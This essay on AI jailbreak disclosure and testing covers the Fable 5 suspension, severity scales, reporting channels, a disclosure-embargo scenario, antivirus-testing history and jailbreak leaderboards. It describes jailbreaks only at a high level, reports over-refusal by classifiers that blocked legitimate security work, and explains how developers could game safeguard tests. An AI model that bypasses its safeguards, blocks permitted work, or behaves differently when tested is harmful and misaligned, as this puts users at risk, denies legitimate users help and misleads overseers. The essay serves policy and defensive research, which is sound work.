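Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence". Anthropic had to work out which report was behind the order. The company described the jailbreak as narrow, meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour, and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The statement doesn't address whether Amodei refused to act. He may well have declined because he thought the problem was minor, in which case both accounts could be mostly true.

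Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first programme for rewarding outside researchers, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tested the technique on known flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws. The report discussed no new flaws in real software. She thought that the government had misread the research and that defenders need to use models in this way.

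Anthropic later tested the same tasks on other models, and less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic's first statement hadn't mentioned that Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could easily check it.

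The dispute was partly about what to measure. Sacks argued that any bypass was serious because the model behind the safeguards was, in effect, a cyberweapon. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what it had got the model to produce. Anthropic's approach is better for rating a particular jailbreak, but Sacks had a reasonable concern that someone might extend the technique to more dangerous tasks. Testing for that means trying variants of the technique, which takes time and expertise.

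The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after what CyberScoop describes as weeks of negotiation, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this kind of side effect, saying that nobody could stop the technique without making the model worse at finding bugs.

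### Deciding whether to report a rival's flaw

Before reporting a jailbreak in a rival's model, a company should test whether older and weaker models can do the same task without a jailbreak. This might take a day, and it would show whether the jailbreak gives attackers anything new. The company's report should state the result prominently, because an official who reads that a model wrote exploit code may not know that many other models can write the same code. It isn't publicly known whether Amazon ran this test before the government heard about its findings.

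The company should also send the rival the full report, no later than it tells anyone else. The rival can usually reproduce the problem fastest and is the only one that can fix it. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, which covers jailbreaks, so they had a suitable channel. It is unclear whether Amazon used it first.

The company should sometimes tell the government immediately, such as when criminals are already using the jailbreak to attack hospitals. It should also tell the government if the rival won't fix a serious flaw. But the companies should agree on deadlines in advance, since a rival that is still investigating can easily seem to be refusing to act.

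The Fable 5 episode may make companies more reluctant to report flaws. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so its own customers lost Fable 5 too. A less friendly rival might instead exaggerate a minor flaw to get a competitor's model withdrawn. There is no sign that Amazon did this, and its investment in Anthropic gave it a good reason not to. But antivirus companies had to learn to check what competitors sent them before acting on it, and governments should likewise check reports before they shut down a product.

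### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes to score each jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts. The score is lower if many of the results are wrong, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out the good ones.
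- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack, for someone who already knows the technique.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. It gets the full score if it's already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted researcher is keeping it confidential.

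The scores add up to one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor can raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer couldn't fix the jailbreak soon.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of programs, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that produced essentially the same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner can already detect the flaw.

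Under this rule, Amazon's jailbreak would probably be rated CJS-0 too. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, which published the rule only days after the government lifted the controls. But the rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rarely an emergency.

A developer could abuse the rule if the comparison included other jailbroken models. Suppose five models will all write the same dangerous exploit when jailbroken. Each developer could point to the other four, rate its own jailbreak as zero and leave it unfixed. Assessors should compare a jailbreak with what other models do while their safeguards are working. Anthropic made this kind of comparison when it said that other models could find the flaws in the Amazon report without a bypass.

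Discoverability also makes the rating depend on what the researcher does, since keeping a jailbreak secret lowers its score and posting it online raises it. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it would be a bad basis for deciding how much to pay the researcher. The rating also needs updating if the technique leaks.

### What CVSS got wrong

For about two decades, security teams have scored software flaws from 0 to 10 with CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) argues that CVSS works well as a common language for describing flaws but badly for deciding which to fix first, because the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The article cites research finding that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS score alone was no better than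 choosing at random. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, has replaced CVSS-based deadlines for fixing flaws with a decision framework that uses more of this context.

AI developers can search their recent traffic to find out whether anyone is exploiting a jailbreak. This is harder for software companies, which usually can't see what happens on their customers' machines. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. An assessor could report the result of such a search alongside the severity level, since a medium-severity jailbreak that criminals are using may deserve attention before a high-severity one that nobody else knows about.

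Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The developer often doesn't know how a customer uses its model, so the customer has to judge the risk. Most companies never adjusted CVSS scores for their own circumstances, and they probably won't adjust jailbreak scores either.

Resilient Cyber also warns about incompatible scales, and several already exist. CNAS proposes an axis for depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working through a long task by an AI agent. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and vendors a technique affects, and this count would be especially useful to an exchange. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is developing a broader scale for flaws in AI systems. Resilient Cyber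 favours OWASP as the host of the jailbreak scale, though Resilient Cyber's author helped to found the OWASP project.

The preliminary scale that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November 2026 keeps the four considerations from the July draft by Anthropic and its partners. The main change is that the proposal now comes from a group that includes OpenAI and Meta. Governments will find it easier to rely on the scale if the forum's tests show that different assessors reach similar ratings.

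The wider backing makes a common scale more likely, but the companies that wrote it still sell the models it rates. The same problem could affect a new standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch by early 2027. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan to create it without government oversight. Developers have the expertise to draft a scale, but someone else should apply it when a rating is disputed. The forum's scale also covers only cyberattacks, so developers still need a common way to rate jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons.

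### Where researchers can send a report

A good scale is little help to researchers who can't get a developer to read their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. Both writers have a stake in this. Barton-Cooper is the researcher who received only an automated reply from SpaceXAI, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

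OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay researchers for finding jailbreaks that help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

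Developers need some confidentiality, because a working jailbreak for weapons instructions could do serious harm if a researcher published it too early. But that reason mostly disappears once every affected developer has fixed the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that confidentiality agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They also point out that a researcher who signs one may not be allowed to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

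Researchers who don't join a bounty programme have few good options. They may have broken the developer's terms of use by looking for jailbreaks, and the legal protection that companies offer to security researchers may not cover them. Some publish what they find. Others could sell it, and Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid reporting channels could push researchers towards the black market.

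After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic opened a much better channel for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish the findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the channel doesn't pay submitters, and at first it covered only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure led Anthropic to open it, since the company's programme for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction is still much more restrictive.

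Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It asks people to use the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples, as Peng and colleagues found in their rapid response experiment. Anthropic's new classifier also took less than three weeks. Google is probably right that a lasting fix takes longer, especially one that doesn't block legitimate requests. But software companies accept reports of flaws that take months to fix, and a slow fix is a reason to learn about the problem sooner.

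The tools in Google's products are also poorly suited to reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found they could mark an answer as unsafe or fill in a form about illegal content. Neither option let them describe how the jailbreak worked, and neither guaranteed a response.

They also complain that developers grade reports themselves, often by criteria that researchers can't see. A developer that advertises its model as resistant to attack has an incentive to give a successful jailbreak a low grade. In Gleave's experience, developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixing them. Researchers can have the opposite incentive, because a higher grade may bring them more money or attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest publishing the criteria and letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could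 overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in published statistics.

### Who should receive reports and tell governments

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose a clearinghouse, an independent body that would receive jailbreak reports all year and grade them on a common scale. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an agreed embargo during which everyone would keep the finding private while developers fixed it. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would help the researcher publish the finding and would pay them a developer-funded bounty. It would also publish how often jailbreaks occurred, how severe they were and how long each developer took to fix them.

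One model for handling reports from outside researchers is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988, CERT/CC has accepted reports of software flaws, helped the affected companies coordinate their fixes, and published advisories. No single company can keep a report secret, because CERT/CC can tell the other affected companies and eventually the public.

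In July 2026, researchers from Carnegie Mellon and five other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. Using that process could avoid years of work setting up a new organisation. But the project is at an early stage, and developers can ignore it. CERT/CC would also need people who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a biological weapon, which is very different from judging a software flaw.

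CNAS would give the US government a larger role. It proposes a permanent process run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA). The two agencies would collect reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test it on other developers' models and rate it before officials decided what to do. If this process had existed in June, officials could have known how Fable 5 compared with other models before they issued an order. But researchers, especially those outside the US, might hesitate to send jailbreaks to the NSA, because it also breaks into foreign computer systems and could use the jailbreaks itself.

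Hersman notes that governments may know from secret intelligence which groups are trying to build weapons and what help they need, but developers can't see most of that intelligence. A fusion centre would combine government and industry information. Hersman describes the Fable 5 response as a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, and expects a biological version of the problem to be harder. Cyberattacks are common enough that companies and governments have experience sharing information about them, but biological attacks are rare and much of the relevant intelligence is highly classified.

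| Body | Who would run it | What it would see | Whom it would tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC, using FLARE-AI | A university research institute | Reports from researchers | Affected developers, then the public |
| Clearinghouse | An independent organisation, with bounties paid by developers | Full jailbreaks and test results | Affected developers and governments together, then the public |
| CNAS's process | CAISI and the NSA | Reported jailbreaks and tests on many models | Other government agencies, and the public when safe |
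| Fusion centre | Government, working with developers | Secret intelligence and developers' own findings | Officials and developers' staff with permission to see it |

These bodies could work together, but one organisation shouldn't do all their jobs. A clearinghouse needs researchers to trust that it will credit them and let them publish, while a fusion centre has to keep most of what it knows secret. If researchers sent their reports straight to the fusion centre, officials might classify the findings, which would prevent the researchers and many affected developers from discussing them. It would be better for the clearinghouse to receive the reports and for the fusion centre to tell it which kinds of jailbreak are most urgent. CAISI could repeat the tests when a developer disputes a rating.

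The clearinghouse shouldn't send governments every jailbreak, because officials would receive more minor ones than they could check. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly about "significant" jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so that officials can test them. A severity scale could make this promise more precise. For example, developers could report high and critical jailbreaks within 24 hours, medium ones in a monthly summary, and only the number of lower ones. To reduce the damage from a leak, the first notice could describe the danger and the affected models but leave out the jailbreak itself.

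### An embargo with three developers

Suppose a student finds a universal jailbreak that gets detailed instructions for a chemical weapon from the models of three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The student could submit the jailbreak to Alder's bug bounty, but Alder's NDA might then prevent the student from warning Birch and Cedar. The student sends it to a clearinghouse instead.

| Day | Clearinghouse | Developers |
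|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the encrypted report and confirms receipt | – |
| 1 | Reproduces the jailbreak on all three models, has a chemist check the answers, and sends the full report to all three developers and a short notice to the government | Alder and Birch reply, while Cedar sends an automated message |
| 2 | Phones Cedar's head of security | Alder and Birch block the exact text and close variants |
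| 4 | Writes to Cedar's chief executive and gives the government evidence that Cedar's model is still vulnerable | Cedar doesn't reply |
| 14 | Tries 200 variants on Alder's and Birch's models, and none work | Alder and Birch have retrained their classifiers |
| 30 | The planned embargo ends | Cedar's model is still vulnerable |

Thirty days is shorter than most software embargoes. CERT/CC has traditionally aimed to publish after 45 days, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90. Software companies need some of that time for customers to install the update, but Alder and Birch can protect everyone who uses their hosted models as soon as they change their own systems.

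A long embargo also gives other people more time to find the jailbreak. If there is a 0.5% chance each day that it leaks or that an attacker discovers it independently, the total chance is about 14% over 30 days and 36% over 90. The daily chance could be much higher for a simple jailbreak, since many people try similar ideas.

On day 30 the clearinghouse has to decide what to publish. With a software flaw, it would usually publish the details even if one company hadn't responded, because that company's customers could then switch off the faulty feature or change products. Publishing this jailbreak would mostly help people who wanted to make chemical weapons. Knowing the prompt wouldn't help potential victims protect themselves, and most of them probably don't use Cedar's model.

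But if the clearinghouse kept everything secret until Cedar responded, any developer could avoid bad publicity by ignoring the clearinghouse's emails. As a reasonable compromise, the clearinghouse could keep the technique private but publish the type of harm, its severity, the dates on which Alder and Birch fixed their models, and the fact that Cedar hadn't responded. Some attackers would then know that Cedar's model was worth trying, so the clearinghouse should warn Cedar a week before publishing and give the government that week to act.

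The government should have acted before then, because it has known since day 4 that Cedar's model gives out weapons instructions. CNAS lists several responses, from fixing the individual jailbreak to checking users' identities to shutting the model down completely. Officials could begin by asking Cedar to block detailed chemistry questions while it investigates, and ask any cloud companies that host the model to do the same. A complete shutdown would be much easier to justify here than it was for Fable 5, because the clearinghouse has reproduced the result and a chemist has confirmed the danger. Officials would still need a suitable legal power. An order that applied only to foreign nationals would make little sense if the danger were the same whoever used the model.

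The student could publish a general account on day 30 and the technique once Cedar had fixed or withdrawn its model. If Cedar had released the model for anyone to download, fixing or withdrawing it would not remove the copies people already had, so the clearinghouse might have to keep the details private for years. It should still pay the student on day 30, because otherwise Cedar's silence would cost the student money.

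The embargo should end early if the jailbreak appears on a public forum. The clearinghouse would then immediately send the jailbreak to every developer it works with, including those whose models had resisted it in the first tests, because attackers would soon try variations of it on all the developers' models.

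## Testing safeguards independently

A developer can fix every jailbreak it hears about and still have weak safeguards, because the worst ones may not have been reported. Customers and governments can compare developers more fairly if an outsider tries the same attacks on every developer's models. Antivirus buyers have had such comparisons since the 1990s. Several organisations published comparisons of AI safeguards in 2026, and these organisations already face many of the problems that antivirus testers have argued about for decades.

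### What antivirus tests measure

Three European organisations run the best-known antivirus tests. AV-TEST, in Germany, gives each product up to six points for protection, six for speed and six for usability, which it judges mainly by counting false alarms. AV-Comparatives, in Austria, publishes separate tests of protection, false alarms and speed. Virus Bulletin, in Britain, passes or fails each product. In the early years of its VB100 award, a product had to detect every virus on the WildList and raise no false alarms on a collection of clean files to pass.

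Protection tests need fresh malware. Vendors add signatures for most new malware within days or weeks, so a test on last year's files would show little difference between products. AV-Comparatives opens live malicious web addresses in one test and runs recently collected malware in another. Testers find new samples by setting up decoy computers to attract attacks, crawling suspicious websites, and using feeds from vendors. They also have to run each file on an unprotected machine first to check that it works, because a product shouldn't lose marks for ignoring a broken file.

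A product could pass any protection test by blocking every program it didn't recognise. AV-Comparatives' *Spotlight on security* gives this as the reason for the false alarm test the lab has run since August 2008. The lab collects clean programs from ordinary users' computers, partly through repair shops, and from download sites and magazine discs. Some vendors would prefer a collection of popular, digitally signed programs that their products already recognise. That would make the test nearly useless, since most false alarms involve programs with fewer than 100 users.

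### How false alarms change a ranking

AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) covers 19 consumer products.

| False alarms | Products | AV-Comparatives' label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 | Kaspersky, Trend Micro, Bitdefender, Total Defense, Avast, AVG, K7, Norton, ESET, G DATA | Few |
| 17 | VIPRE | Many |
| 23 to 28 | Quick Heal, Microsoft, Malwarebytes | Very many |
| 45 to 85 | Avira, F-Secure, TotalAV, McAfee, Panda | Remarkably many |

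Bitdefender raised seven false alarms. VIPRE raised the same seven, with identical detection names, and ten more with names that Bitdefender didn't use, so it appears to combine Bitdefender's engine with a detector of its own. Adding a detector can't reduce the amount of malware a product catches, so a ranking by detection alone would probably put VIPRE level with Bitdefender or above it. But AV-Comparatives also lowers a product's score if it raises more than ten false alarms, so VIPRE loses marks for its extra detector while Bitdefender keeps its full score.

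Vendors often dispute findings that their products wrongly flagged harmless programs. They have told AV-Comparatives that a program was too new or too old, that it was only available in Chinese, that no customer had complained, or that other products flagged it too. AV-Comparatives rejects most of these excuses because a rule that wrongly flags a rare program may later flag a popular one. AI developers could make nearly all the same excuses when their classifiers block harmless requests.

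### How a test can go wrong

Testers often get samples from the vendors they are testing. Suppose a test uses 1,000 samples and one vendor supplied 300 of them. If every product detects 90% of the files its maker hasn't seen, and that vendor's product detects all 300 of its own, it scores 93% while the other vendors score 90%. Leading products often differ by less than a percentage point, so the advantage would decide the ranking. A tester can avoid this by leaving each vendor's own samples out of its score.

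Vendors can also tune their products to the test. In 2015 the three European testers jointly withdrew that year's awards from Qihoo 360, a Chinese vendor. Qihoo had sent the testers versions with Bitdefender's engine switched on, while most of its users in China had versions with that engine off. Qihoo denied cheating.

Testers also have a financial conflict of interest. They charge vendors to take part or to use awards in advertisements, so a tester that publishes harsh results may lose customers. NSS Labs, an American firm, had less reason to please vendors because it sold much of its research to the companies that buy security products. But it closed in 2020, so charging buyers may not be a reliable way to fund tests either.

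Some vendors have tried to prevent tests. TechTarget reports that NSS Labs criticised CrowdStrike and many other vendors for licence terms that forbid customers from testing a product without the vendor's permission. In 2017 CrowdStrike asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its software, but the judge refused. The two companies settled in 2019, and NSS Labs withdrew the result.

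### AMTSO's standard and the NSS Labs lawsuit

Vendors and testers founded AMTSO in 2008 to improve these tests. By 2018 it had 51 members, including NSS Labs and most of the large vendors, according to SecurityWeek's *Simmering Tensions in the Antivirus World Erupt Again*. AMTSO adopted its first testing standard in May 2018.

Under the standard, a tester notifies AMTSO and publishes a detailed plan before the test starts, so vendors can point out problems. The tester must also disclose how it funded the test and any conflicts of interest. AMTSO then checks whether the tester followed the process. It doesn't certify that the results are right, and a tester could comply fully while using a poor set of samples.

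AMTSO's Real-Time Threat List helps testers choose samples. Member vendors submit malware with data on where and how often they saw it, so testers can draw a set that matches what users in a particular region currently face. Because many vendors contribute, no single one is likely to dominate the set. But the list can't include malware that every vendor missed, which is often what a buyer most wants to know about.

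In September 2018, NSS Labs sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET. It alleged that the vendors had agreed to allow tests of their products only by testers who followed AMTSO's standard, which would shut out NSS Labs. Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors* reports that NSS Labs also accused the defendants of threatening to stop doing business with testers who voted against the standard. A later US Department of Justice court filing describes NSS Labs' argument that the agreement was a group boycott, which antitrust law condemns without weighing any benefits.

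AMTSO replied that it was a standards development organisation, which would have entitled it to be judged under the more lenient rule of reason. CrowdStrike called the suit baseless and accused NSS Labs of running a pay-to-play business. The court dismissed the complaint in August 2019, and NSS Labs filed an amended version in October. Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, says NSS Labs dropped the case on 3 December, a day before it had to answer another motion to dismiss. NSS Labs (2019) stressed that it dropped the case "without prejudice", which left it free to sue again. It never did, so no court decided whether the vendors had conspired.

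NSS Labs didn't prove its allegation, but it was plausible enough to be a warning. Vendors had most of the money in AMTSO's market and a direct interest in the test results. If a few of them had agreed to deal only with testers that followed the voluntary standard, it would have become compulsory in practice.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Software randomly combined these into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The researchers tried the attacks on four models, using 360 harmful requests about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

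Testing every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the testers started with eight requests in each of the five areas. An attack that worked on at least half of the requests in an area went on to a second set of 24. If it passed again, they tried it on all 72 requests in that area. They called it a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of those.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
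|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. Someone who knew which combinations to try would probably spend much less than $278, since 46% of the expert's attacks worked reliably on Gemini, compared with only 1.8% of the random ones.

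The $14,000 is a lower limit on the price, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could still be one in 5,000. FAR.AI could raise the limit by running more attacks, even if the models stayed the same. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers, which cost more but tend to work better on well-defended models.

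The leaderboard probably undercounts jailbreaks as well. Timm and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether each answer would help an attacker, and compared its verdicts with staff members' labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If it misses the same share in every test, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to count 75% as successes, so an attack that worked 90% of the time could have gone uncounted on any of the models. The undercount is unlikely to change the ranking, because the gap between the two pairs of models is so large.

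FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer has to block known and easily discoverable versions of these attacks well enough that none reliably gets the model to help with weapons or hacking. It is hard for a developer to argue that the standard is unrealistic, because it rests on defences that several developers already use, such as separate filters for requests and answers and monitors that read the model's reasoning. As with the old VB100, passing shows only that a product handles threats its maker should already know about.

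But VB100 also required that a product not flag clean files, and FAR.AI's test includes no harmless requests. A model that refused to discuss chemistry at all would get a perfect score on chemical weapons. Anthropic gave Fable 5's classifiers a wide safety margin that blocks a lot of legitimate security work, so some of Fable 5's strong result on hacking may come from that caution, though the leaderboard doesn't show how much.

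### Attacks from contests and public tests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and sells protection for them, gets its attacks from public contests. It has run 19 contests since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company offered another $300,000 when it relaunched the contests in October. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has results for 78 models on 17 tests, and the company keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them.

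The tracker measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. With 200 attempts, the chances would be 94% and nearly 100%. A fourfold difference in break rate may therefore matter little against a patient attacker, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and bans the account.

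Real attempts to break a model aren't statistically independent, because some people are much better at it than others. In the contest that ended on 27 November, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages. Only 1,179 of them broke a model, but those who did averaged more than 130 breaks each. An average break rate therefore overstates the danger from a typical user and understates it from a skilled one. Gray Swan could publish the success rate of the best tenth of participants alongside the average.

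The chemical and biological scores count only broken safeguards, so a model can score better by refusing too much, as it can on FAR.AI's leaderboard. The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, avoids this. The company's *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) explains that the index pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the harmful requests refused.

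Suppose a score counts refusing harmful requests twice as much as answering harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score 67. One that refused 99% of harmful requests but answered only 60% of harmless ones would score 86, and one that handled 95% of each correctly would score 95. On FAR.AI's leaderboard or Gray Swan's chemical test, the model that refused everything would come first.

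The index combines five tests. Artificial Analysis wrote one, which checks whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques, and adapted the other four from public tests. One of those four is based on OR-Bench, a collection of about 80,000 prompts that includes many harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Stanford AIMS Lab's smaller edition of *OR-Bench* detects refusals by looking for typical refusal phrases, so it would miss an answer that politely avoided the question. A developer can also easily tune its model to public tests by training it on their questions. Evaluators would then have to rely on the private test to find out whether the model had learned anything more general.

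Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs downloadable models without any separate safety classifier. The test is harsh on companies that recommend adding one, but it is realistic, because an attacker running the model on their own hardware would leave the classifier out.

### Which testers are independent

| | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
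| Ties to developers | Non-profit that also tests models for developers | Sells tests to developers, who also help to fund its prizes | Partners include NVIDIA and Microsoft, which make models |
| Source of attacks | Public techniques, adapted and recombined | Contest entries | Four public tests and one of its own |
| Age of results | June and July 2026, with updates planned for major releases | Includes models from November 2026 | December 2026, with a live leaderboard |
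| Secrecy | Full report only for developers, governments and established researchers | Private test questions | Mostly public questions |
| Harmless requests | Not tested | Not part of the weapons scores | Part of the score |
| Developers' input | Saw the full report before publication and could correct errors | Can report errors, as anyone can | Some helped to draw up the list of risks |

Gray Swan's tests are probably the hardest to prepare for, but the company also has the most obvious conflict of interest. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Its *Latest News* says "leading AI labs" helped to offer the October prize money. In December Gray Swan also added results to the tracker for a version of an NVIDIA model that carries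 the name of its Cygnet line, so it appears to be ranking one of its own products against other companies'. None of this shows that the scores are biased, but they would be easier to trust if Gray Swan listed what each developer paid it next to that developer's results.

Developers have begun to set criteria for their own testers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It also announces that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will get access similar to an employee's and will publish their findings. METR can learn much more this way than an outsider with an ordinary account. But Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, whereas outsiders can test a public model without an invitation.

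*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas and seven principles that OpenAI published for outside assessors in September. One principle is that developers should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This is reasonable, as it was for the student's jailbreak in the embargo example, but only with a fixed deadline. Otherwise, a developer could delay a bad result until after it releases its next model. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about whether the evaluators are independent and whether the science is ready. If developers keep writing these rules alone, a tester who disagrees with them will have the same complaint that NSS Labs had about AMTSO.

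### What an AMTSO for AI could do

A similar body for AI safeguards could adopt much of AMTSO's standard. Testers would publish their methods in advance, disclose their funding and let developers dispute results on grounds set beforehand. Each test would include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions from security staff and chemistry teachers. Developers would agree not to enforce terms of use that forbid safeguard testing, and to restore a tester's banned accounts once the tester identified itself. To avoid another NSS Labs dispute, developers should hold a minority of the votes and promise to cooperate equally with testers who reject the standard.

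AMTSO's rule on advance notice would need to change. An AI developer that knew the test dates could make its classifiers stricter for that week and relax them afterwards, without changing the model's name or telling anyone. It might also recognise the tester's accounts and apply the stricter settings only to those. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game, and that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. Testers could announce a three-month period and choose the week themselves. They should also use ordinary accounts that the developer can't link to them.

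Including harmless requests makes this kind of tuning riskier, because a developer that tightened its classifier for the test would probably also block more legitimate questions and lose marks for it. If the tester sent both kinds of request from the same accounts, the developer couldn't easily apply different settings to each.

Developers also change hosted models for good reasons, and no standard can stop test results from becoming outdated when they do. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, after Anthropic had brought it back with a stricter classifier. A tester who finished in June would have measured different safeguards under the same model name, and could well have reported different numbers of jailbreaks and false positives.

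Antivirus products change too, because vendors update signatures many times a day and run some detection on their own servers. But a tester can install every product on identical machines, test them all on the same file within minutes, and often save a copy of the installed program as evidence. With a hosted model, the tester can save only the prompts and answers, so repeating a disputed test later may not settle the dispute, because the model may have changed.

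To reduce the problem, developers could publish a dated list of changes to their safeguards, without technical details, and keep old versions running for a few months so that the tester could recheck disputed results. The tester could also repeat a fixed sample of attacks just before publication. If 25 of 500 attacks worked in the first round and 23 in the second, little has changed. If only five worked in the second, the developer has probably improved its defences, and the tester should publish both figures with their dates. The tester should check that the developer didn't simply block those 500 prompts before calling the change an improvement.

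### Should testers use the shared pool?

Developers' shared pool of jailbreaks could work like AMTSO's threat list. It would give testers recently used attacks, which are hard for outsiders to get any other way. FAR.AI relied mostly on techniques already public, and Gray Swan's contestants compete for prizes, so their attacks may differ from those criminals use.

A test that includes attacks from the shared pool would favor the pool's members, who would already have seen them. Suppose a test contains 300 attacks from the pool and 700 new ones. A member has fixed 90% of the pool's attacks, while a non-member blocks 50% of them. Both block 80% of the new attacks. The member would score 83% and the non-member 71%, although they block new attacks equally well.

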